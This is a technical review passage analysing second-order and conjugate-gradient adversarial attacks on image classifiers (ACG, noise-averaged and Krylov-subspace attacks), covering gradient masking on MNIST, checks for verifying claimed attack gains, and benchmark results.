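Momentum adds a fixed share of the old direction to the new gradient. Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, compute that share from the latest change in the gradient. Their Auto Conjugate Gradient attack (ACG) updates its direction $s$ and the image as follows:

$$y = g^{(k-1)} - g^{(k)}, \qquad \beta = \frac{-\,g^{(k)\top} y}{s^{(k-1)\top} y},$$

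$$s^{(k)} = g^{(k)} + \beta\,s^{(k-1)}, \qquad x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\!\left(x^{(k)} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(s^{(k)})\right).$$

The step length $\eta$ follows APGD's rule. If $y$ is zero, the attack sets $\beta$ to zero and follows the gradient.

This formula makes $s^{(k)}$ perpendicular to $y$. On a quadratic loss, $y$ is minus the Hessian times the last step, so a move along $s^{(k)}$ leaves the slope along the last step unchanged. In the classical method, a line search has just brought that slope to zero, and leaving it at zero preserves the progress already made. ACG does no line search, so the slope may be far from zero. ACG also takes the sign of $s^{(k)}$, and the result is generally not perpendicular to $y$.

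ACG can move a pixel value in the opposite direction to its gradient. Suppose the last direction and gradient were both $(4, 1)$ and the new gradient is $(3, 0.5)$. Then $y = (1, 0.5)$, $\beta = -0.72$ and the new direction is $(0.11, -0.22)$. Following either gradient would brighten the second pixel value, but ACG darkens it by the full step length. This happens because the formula cancels most of what the two gradients have in common, and taking the sign then turns the small remainder into a full step.

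Yamamura and colleagues compared ACG with APGD on 64 robust networks: 42 for CIFAR-10, 17 for CIFAR-100 and five for ImageNet. Both attacks used the logit margin, 100 iterations and five starting points. ACG fooled more images on 63 of the networks. Its advantage was below 1 point on 57 of them, between 1.0 and 1.2 points on five, and 6.1 points on the remaining one. On about three-quarters of the networks, ACG with one starting point did at least as well as APGD with five. The two attacks took nearly the same time per iteration, so using one starting point instead of five saves time.

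The improvement is consistent, but several of their experiments suggest that it has little to do with following curvature accurately.

- **The strongest rival changed more often.** On CIFAR-10, the rival class in the logit margin changed at least once for 42% of images under ACG and for 1.4% under APGD. Among images that only ACG fooled, 96% ended with a different rival from the one APGD had pursued.
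- **Negative values of $\beta$ produced most of the gain.** Many conjugate-gradient programs replace negative values with zero. When Yamamura and colleagues did this on three networks, ACG became slightly weaker than APGD on two. On the third, the one with the 6.1-point advantage, it kept only 1.0 point.
- **Only the longest steps needed conjugate directions.** On that same network, using them only while the step was $2\varepsilon$, and plain gradients afterwards, gave the same success rate as the full attack, 55.77%. Using plain gradients for the longest steps and conjugate directions afterwards gave 50.85%, compared with 49.67% for APGD.

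A step of $2\varepsilon$ can move a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other, and a local quadratic model is unlikely to be accurate over that distance. The gradient of a ReLU network's logit margin is also constant within each linear piece, so the gradient difference $y$ is nonzero only when a step crosses into another piece or changes which wrong class scores highest. ACG seems to work mainly by moving around more and trying more wrong classes.

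An attack can get the same benefit by targeting several classes in turn. AutoAttack already does this when it attacks the rescaled margin, trying nine target classes. When Yamamura and colleagues replaced AutoAttack's cross-entropy APGD with ACG, the success rate changed by between −0.03 and 0.04 points on seven of eight networks and rose by 0.32 points on the eighth. The gain was 0.04 points on the network where ACG had beaten APGD by 6.1 points.

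Their follow-up, *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Yamamura, Oe and colleagues, 2024), supports the same explanation. They rescale both the direction and the step length, and report better results than ACG, especially on ImageNet networks with many classes. They attribute the improvement to a greater distance between successive points, which makes the network's outputs more varied.

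### Step length or direction

Curvature is likely to be more useful for choosing a step's length than its direction. The length is a single number that can be estimated from two slopes. A Newton direction requires the curvature in every direction that matters, and an untargeted attack then has to deal with the sign and proportions of the step. Mistakes in length are also easier to correct, since the attack can check whether the loss rose and shorten the next step if it did not. Under an L-infinity limit, taking the sign of a carefully scaled direction discards most of its information but does not undo a change in step length.

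The evidence only partly supports this idea. APGD gained 0.8 to 1.9 points over a good fixed step while following ordinary gradients, and SORA's step rule prevented a collapse on PathMNIST. By contrast, Yao and colleagues' curvature-based directions made single-step attacks weaker. But an adjustable step does not always help much. SORA's step hardly changed on CIFAR-10, and the adaptive trust-region radius was no better overall than a well-tuned fixed one.

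ACG is the main counterexample, because it uses APGD's step rule but outperforms APGD by changing the direction. Its gains show that the gradient is not always the best direction to follow, but they seem to come from exploration, so they aren't evidence that accurate curvature improves the direction.

None of these experiments tests the secant rule in a multi-step attack on a fully trained classifier. PGD could apply the rule without extra gradients, because each iteration already provides the slope at both ends of the last step. Comparing it with APGD's halving rule, using the same directions, loss and number of iterations, would show whether estimating the peak is better than waiting for the attack to overshoot it.

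## Checking a claim that a second-order attack is stronger

A new second-order attack usually differs from its baseline in more than its use of curvature, and any of the other differences can produce a gain. Two attacks need especially careful checking because their reported gains are larger than most described so far. In *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019), Li, Chen and colleagues reduced one MNIST network's accuracy to 3.2%, where PGD had left it at 91.7%. Qian and colleagues (2022) reported that their attack was stronger than AutoAttack on most of the robust networks they tested.

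### Seven checks

Several of these checks guard against problems encountered in a benchmark of existing attacks by Cinà and colleagues. Cinà and colleagues score an attack by how close it comes to the smallest perturbations that any attack in their pool has found. A score of 100% means the attack matched the pool's best result on every image.

1. Use the same loss, norm and perturbation limit for both attacks, and measure the final images to confirm that they respect the limit. Two implementations of APGD scored 36.2% and 95.9% on ImageNet under the L2 norm, and the difference that Cinà and colleagues noticed was the default loss.
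2. Give both attacks the same number of forward and backward passes. One iteration of a second-order attack can take dozens of gradients, so a comparison at equal iterations favours it.
3. Tune the baseline's step size, give it several random starts and keep its best image instead of its last. The starts have to fit within the budget, though. One APGD implementation that used five starts by default scored about 26% under the L1 norm on CIFAR-10, compared with 90.9% for one that used a single start.
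4. Attack several networks whose accuracy is normal for their training method. Under the L-infinity norm, one implementation of FAB scored 98.4% on one defended CIFAR-10 network and 0.6% on another, whose defense obscures the gradient.
5. Run a gradient-free attack. Such attacks are usually weaker than PGD, so if one turns out much stronger, the network is probably masking its gradients.
6. Remove the curvature term and change nothing else.
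7. Compare the attacks image by image.

A NeurIPS (2019) review gives an idea of the effort the third check requires. The reviewer suggested running PGD with 1,000 steps and perhaps 20 random starts to provide evidence that a defense was not masking its gradients.

The sixth check is the only one that isolates the effect of curvature. For a Newton-type attack, it replaces $H^{-1}g$ with $g$ and rescales the step to its original length. For an attack that adds random noise $d$ to the image, it averages the gradients at $x+d$ and $x-d$, which cancels the Hessian's contributions. If the attack works just as well after this change, its strength comes from something other than curvature.

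The seventh check matters because the differences between attacks are often small. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, the new attack alone fools 12 and the baseline alone fools 4. If neither attack were better, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time, so this gain of 0.8 percentage points is weak evidence that the new attack is stronger.

### Averaging over noise cancels the Hessian

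Li and colleagues start from the idea that adversarial training makes the loss flat around each image. If the gradient is zero there, the quadratic model reduces to $\tfrac{1}{2}r^\top H r$, and the best step $r$ of a given length lies along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Power iteration finds this eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by $H$. Li and colleagues do one multiplication, using a finite difference, and drop the gradient at $x$ because they assume it is zero:

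$$Hd \approx \frac{\nabla\ell(x+\xi d) - \nabla\ell(x)}{\xi} \approx \frac{\nabla\ell(x+\xi d)}{\xi}.$$

The result is an ordinary gradient at a randomly shifted image. To make it less noisy, they average over Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and then step along the average:

$$\bar g = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\left[\nabla\ell(x+d)\right], \qquad x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\!\left(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\frac{\bar g}{\|\bar g\|_2}\right).$$

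This averaging removes the curvature that the attack was meant to use. If the loss is smooth, the gradient at the shifted image is $g + Hd$ plus terms of second and higher order in $d$. The noise has mean zero, so $Hd$ averages to zero as well, which leaves

$$\bar g = g + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\nabla\,\mathrm{tr}(H) + \dots$$

The first surviving correction depends on third derivatives. For an exactly quadratic loss it vanishes, and $\bar g$ equals the ordinary gradient.

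For example, let $H$ be diagonal with entries 8 and 0.5, and let the gradient be zero before any shift. The shift $d = (0.1, 0.1)$ gives a gradient of $(0.8, 0.05)$, which points almost exactly along the top eigenvector. But the equally likely shift $(-0.1, -0.1)$ gives $(-0.8, -0.05)$, and the two gradients cancel when averaged. With a finite number of samples, the average gradient still has a random error equal to $H$ times the average shift. This error shrinks as the number of samples grows, and Li and colleagues introduced the averaging to reduce this variance.

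A more general way to see what the attack does is to exchange the average and the derivative:

$$\bar g = \nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_d\left[\ell(x+d)\right].$$

So $\bar g$ is the gradient of a smoothed loss, the same quantity that SmoothGrad estimates. This holds for ReLU networks too. The attack is therefore essentially PGD on the smoothed loss.

Blurring can help a lot where the exact derivatives contain no information. Suppose the loss stays constant as a black pixel's value increases from 0 to 0.3, and then rises with a slope of 10. At zero, both the first and second derivatives are zero, so an attack that used the exact Hessian at the original image would get no information about this pixel. But with $\sigma = 0.2$, about 6.7% of the noise samples land above 0.3, so the smoothed slope is 0.67. With $\sigma = 0.05$, almost no samples land above 0.3, and the smoothed slope is only about $10^{-8}$.

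### Why PGD failed on MNIST

Li and colleagues tested networks trained with four adversarial training methods, using L-infinity examples (limit 0.3), L2 examples (limit 4.0) or a mixture for each method. The methods are ordinary adversarial training; TRADES, which penalizes differences between a network's outputs on the original and the attacked image; ensemble adversarial training, which also uses examples made for other networks; and a method that borrows techniques from domain adaptation. The table gives accuracy in percent under L2 attacks.

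| Training method | Training examples | L2 PGD | Noise-averaged attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | L-infinity | 92.8 | 0.0 |
| TRADES | L-infinity | 91.7 | 3.2 |
| Ordinary | mixed | 73.2 | 18.3 |
| TRADES | mixed | 90.4 | 84.2 |
| Ensemble | L-infinity | 65.3 | 65.8 |
| Domain adaptation | L-infinity | 63.6 | 64.0 |
| Ordinary | L2 | 97.0 | 96.6 |
| TRADES | L2 | 91.7 | 81.7 |

The very large gains occur only on networks whose training included L-infinity examples, and they disappear for the ensemble and domain-adaptation methods. A generally better optimizer should have gained something against those methods too. The L-infinity version of the attack was also barely stronger than PGD on networks trained to resist L-infinity attacks, lowering TRADES from 95.6% to 94.7%.

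The limit of 4.0 is large for MNIST, and Li and colleagues anticipated the objection. At 2.0, their attack still reduced accuracy to 41.04%.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, explain why PGD fails by examining the first layer of such a network. All but three of the layer's filters have very small weights. Those three each act on a single pixel and compute roughly $\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha(x_i - 0.3))$ or $\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha(x_i - 0.7))$ for a positive constant $\alpha$. Most MNIST pixels are exactly 0 or 1, so a change of at most 0.3 per pixel hardly ever switches these units on or off.

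An L2 attack can switch them because it can concentrate its changes on some of the pixels. A limit of 2.0 is enough to raise about 44 black pixels to 0.3, and a limit of 4.0 is enough for about 177. But until a pixel crosses the threshold, the strong filters contribute nothing to its gradient, so the gradient doesn't indicate which pixels PGD should raise. The same thing happens in the one-pixel example above, where noise reveals a slope that is missing from the gradient at the image.

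If this explanation is right, an attack that ignores gradients altogether should do well too. Tramèr and Boneh ran the Boundary Attack, which sees only the predicted label, on 1,000 images with an L2 limit of 2.0. Their PGD had 100 steps and 40 restarts. Accuracy in percent was:

| MNIST network trained on | L2 PGD | Boundary Attack | Best L2 attack per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified images | 11.0 | 31.0 | 8.5 |
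| L-infinity examples | 78.1 | 14.0 | 11.3 |
| L2 examples | 74.7 | 81.7 | 71.8 |

The gradient-free attack was far stronger than PGD on the L-infinity network, although it doesn't use curvature either. PGD already had many restarts there, so more computation probably would not have made it as strong. PGD was the stronger attack on the other two networks, as it normally is.

Li and colleagues attribute the weakness of PGD to small gradients, and show that gradients were smaller on the TRADES network than on an ordinary one. Tramèr and Boneh object that small gradients alone cannot explain why PGD works well under the L-infinity norm on the same kind of network. Under that norm, PGD reduced accuracy to 91.1%, while a gradient-free attack reduced it only to 98.5%. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also reports masked gradients in MNIST networks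 trained against several norms at once, so the problem is not limited to one group's code.

The masking explanation also fits the absence of a similar result on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues suspect that the images' higher dimension makes such a flat solution harder to find during training. Another likely reason is that photographs have few pixels at exactly 0 or 1, so simple thresholds would destroy useful information. Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 results show no sign of masking. When they attacked an L-infinity-trained network under the L1 norm, a gradient attack was stronger than a gradient-free one, leaving 19.4% accuracy compared with 52.7%.

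The PGD step in Li and colleagues' comparison may have weakened their baseline further. As printed, it is $\alpha$ times the raw gradient, which becomes tiny where the loss is flat, while the noise-averaged step always has length $\alpha$. They also don't report how many noise samples they used per step, so the two attacks may have used very different amounts of computation.

These doubts don't change the paper's central finding that the networks were vulnerable to L2 perturbations and that L2 PGD missed this vulnerability. But the experiment is evidence that smoothing the loss helps, not that following its curvature does. Repeating the experiment with paired noise would test this directly, without a new network or attack.

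### A Newton direction from a Krylov subspace

Qian and colleagues' attack does use curvature. Each iteration approximates $H^{-1}g$, the flipped Newton step, which loses its minus sign in their derivation and moves least along the most curved directions. To avoid inverting $H$, they look for the step in a Krylov subspace, which contains all combinations of the vectors

$$g,\; Hg,\; H^2g,\; \dots,\; H^{m-1}g.$$

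The GMRES method chooses the combination $\delta$ that minimizes the residual $\|g - H\delta\|_2$, and enlarges the subspace until the residual falls below a tolerance. Each new dimension takes one Hessian-vector product, which the paper's solver estimates from a difference of gradients. The solver starts from $\delta = g$, which slightly changes the subspace but not the idea.

In the earlier example with $g = (1, 1)$ and curvatures of 8 and 0.5, a one-dimensional subspace contains only multiples of the gradient, and the best one is $(0.13, 0.13)$. A two-dimensional subspace gives the exact answer, $(0.125, 2)$, which points almost entirely along the flatter axis. That is the worse of the two directions for an untargeted L2 attack, so a more accurate solve can make the attack weaker.

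On CIFAR-10, Qian and colleagues attacked ResNet-18 networks from several training methods at an L-infinity limit of 8/255. SOAR penalizes a second-order estimate of how much an attack could raise the loss. The last row is a network trained on their own attack. Accuracy in percent was:

| Training method | Unmodified | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack | Li and colleagues' attack | Krylov attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
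| PGD | 80.64 | 42.86 | 40.59 | 40.32 | 38.19 |
| TRADES | 85.61 | 45.38 | 41.34 | 43.49 | 40.26 |
| SCORPIO | 86.58 | 49.56 | 39.27 | 46.82 | 38.75 |
| SOAR | 87.95 | 56.06 | 19.66 | 45.08 | 35.45 |
| Krylov attack | 85.47 | 54.72 | 45.98 | 47.73 | 49.27 |

The 2.4-point lead over AutoAttack on the PGD-trained network would be remarkable, since adding PyGRANSO or the conjugate-gradient attack to a set of gradient attacks gained at most 0.4 points. If the test covered all 10,000 images, the Krylov attack must have fooled the network on at least 240 where AutoAttack did not. Publishing the perturbed images would let anyone confirm the result in minutes, without rerunning the attack.

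On the SOAR network, the Krylov attack missed at least 16% of the images on which AutoAttack succeeded. Single-step FGSM was slightly stronger than 20-step PGD on this network (55.70% accuracy against 56.06%), which is a common sign of gradient masking or a badly chosen step size. Second derivatives come from the same uninformative loss as the gradient, whereas AutoAttack includes a better loss and a gradient-free attack. Qian and colleagues acknowledge SOAR as an exception, but AutoAttack was also stronger on the network trained with their own attack.

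### Reasons for caution about the Krylov results

The accuracies reported for the MNIST networks look wrong. The PGD-trained ResNet-18 classified only 86.34% of unmodified digits correctly, and 55.89% under PGD at 8/255. Tramèr and Boneh's L-infinity-trained network reached 99.1% on unmodified digits and 91.1% under attack, with a perturbation limit nearly ten times larger. Qian and colleagues' undefended network fell to 0.07% under FGSM at 8/255, whereas the one Yao and colleagues attacked still reached 60.37% at 0.1, more than three times that limit. Two of the SOAR network's figures, 87.95% on unmodified images and 56.06% under PGD, are identical on MNIST and CIFAR-10. This may be a copying error, but it makes both tables harder to trust.

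The image-quality figures don't match the stated perturbation limit. Qian and colleagues report the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure that rises as the change gets smaller. If FGSM changes nearly every value by 8/255, the ratio is

$$20\log_{10}\frac{255}{8} \approx 30 \text{ decibels},$$

but they report 74.7 on CIFAR-10. Mixing two pixel scales, 0 to 1 and 0 to 255, would raise 30 to about 78. Even then, a value of 74.7 would mean a typical change of 12 brightness levels instead of 8. The limit may therefore have differed from the stated one, or the measurement may have contained some other error.

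Qian and colleagues also recommend a finite difference width of $10^{-5}$ or less, having found that the attack worked best at such widths and mostly failed at $10^{-2}$. For a vector of length 1, a width of $10^{-5}$ changes a typical CIFAR-10 value by about $1.8 \times 10^{-7}$, which is about three times the spacing between single-precision numbers from 0.5 to 1 ($6 \times 10^{-8}$). On a 224 by 224 image, the typical change is less than half that spacing, so it rounds to nothing for a bright pixel. Running the attack in double precision would show whether the narrow difference measures curvature or mostly rounding error.

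The subspace sizes support the same conclusion. Given the rank limit for ten-class ReLU networks, GMRES should finish within nine dimensions in exact arithmetic. The table shows the dimensions Qian and colleagues report for different residual tolerances.

| Tolerance | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-1}$ | 17 | 22 | 221 |
| $10^{-2}$ | 26 | 38 | 327 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 43 | 65 | 746 |
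| $10^{-4}$ | 71 | 117 | 1,324 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 152 | 243 | 2,196 |
| Rank limit | 9 | 9 | 99 (100 classes) |

Rounding errors could produce the extra dimensions, because noise in the products makes $H$ appear to have full rank. A less worrying explanation is that the program solves for a whole batch at once, in which case the ranks for the individual images add up and could easily account for the reported dimensions. Smooth units would also remove the limit, although a standard ResNet-18 uses ReLU.

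Qian and colleagues compare their attack with PGD by number of iterations, and report that fewer than 4 iterations are competitive with 7 to 20 steps of PGD. But each iteration of their attack needs one gradient at the current image, one for $Hg$ and one for each dimension of the subspace. With a 65-dimensional subspace, four iterations take 268 gradients, enough to run 20-step PGD from 13 random starts.

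This objection doesn't apply to AutoAttack, which can use thousands of passes per image. Qian and colleagues also describe their method as needing no extra storage, but GMRES has to keep every basis vector. Storing 746 of them takes about 450 MB for one ImageNet image.

The theoretical argument doesn't establish that the attack is stronger either. It reuses Tsiligkaridis and Roberts's error bound, which applies to the best point of the quadratic model within the perturbation limit. The step $H^{-1}g$ is generally a different point, so the bound doesn't apply to the attack.

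The CIFAR-10 results could still be right, even if the MNIST table is wrong. But no independent group appears to have replicated them, and the experiment lacks the most important control, a run with the gradient in place of $H^{-1}g$. Qian and colleagues' own table includes a partial substitute for that control. On the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, Li and colleagues' attack did slightly better than AutoAttack, at 40.32%. If the implementation averages over noise as described, the attack achieved this without any Hessian term.

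### Where second-order attacks stand in current benchmarks

No leading attack in the main benchmarks uses second derivatives. AutoAttack, which has no second-order component, is the standard test on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. *Less is more* calls AutoAttack the most used evaluation framework.

Cinà and colleagues compared attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, allowing each at most 2,000 passes per image. Four gradient methods took the first places: σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and versions of APGD. None of them uses a fixed step size.

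The attack closest to a second-order method in that comparison is Yao and colleagues' trust-region attack, which on a ReLU network reduces to gradient steps with an adjustable radius. It used few backward passes but was not among the top five attacks for any norm. Under the L2 norm, it scored 89.1% on an undefended CIFAR-10 network with 141 backward passes, while DDN scored 98.0% with 1,000. On a strongly defended network, it scored 74.7% and found an adversarial example for only 37.5% of the images, even with no limit on the size of the change.

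Most recent work that uses curvature has a purpose other than making attacks stronger. For example, SORA, which Teymourian and colleagues presented at a conference in July 2026, is a training method.

The rankings don't prove that second-order attacks would perform worse, because they include hardly any. Cinà and colleagues' list contains no L-BFGS, PyGRANSO or Krylov attack. A researcher could add one without rerunning the others, since the benchmark stores their results and needs only the new attack's distances for each image.

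The budget would allow the Krylov attack very few iterations. For attacks that work at a fixed limit, the benchmark divides the 2,000 passes among ten trial limits, 200 each. At 65 dimensions, one Krylov iteration takes 134 passes, so the attack could complete only one per trial. At 15 dimensions, which Qian and colleagues say is enough for small images, it could complete five. PGD could take 100 steps in the same 200 passes.
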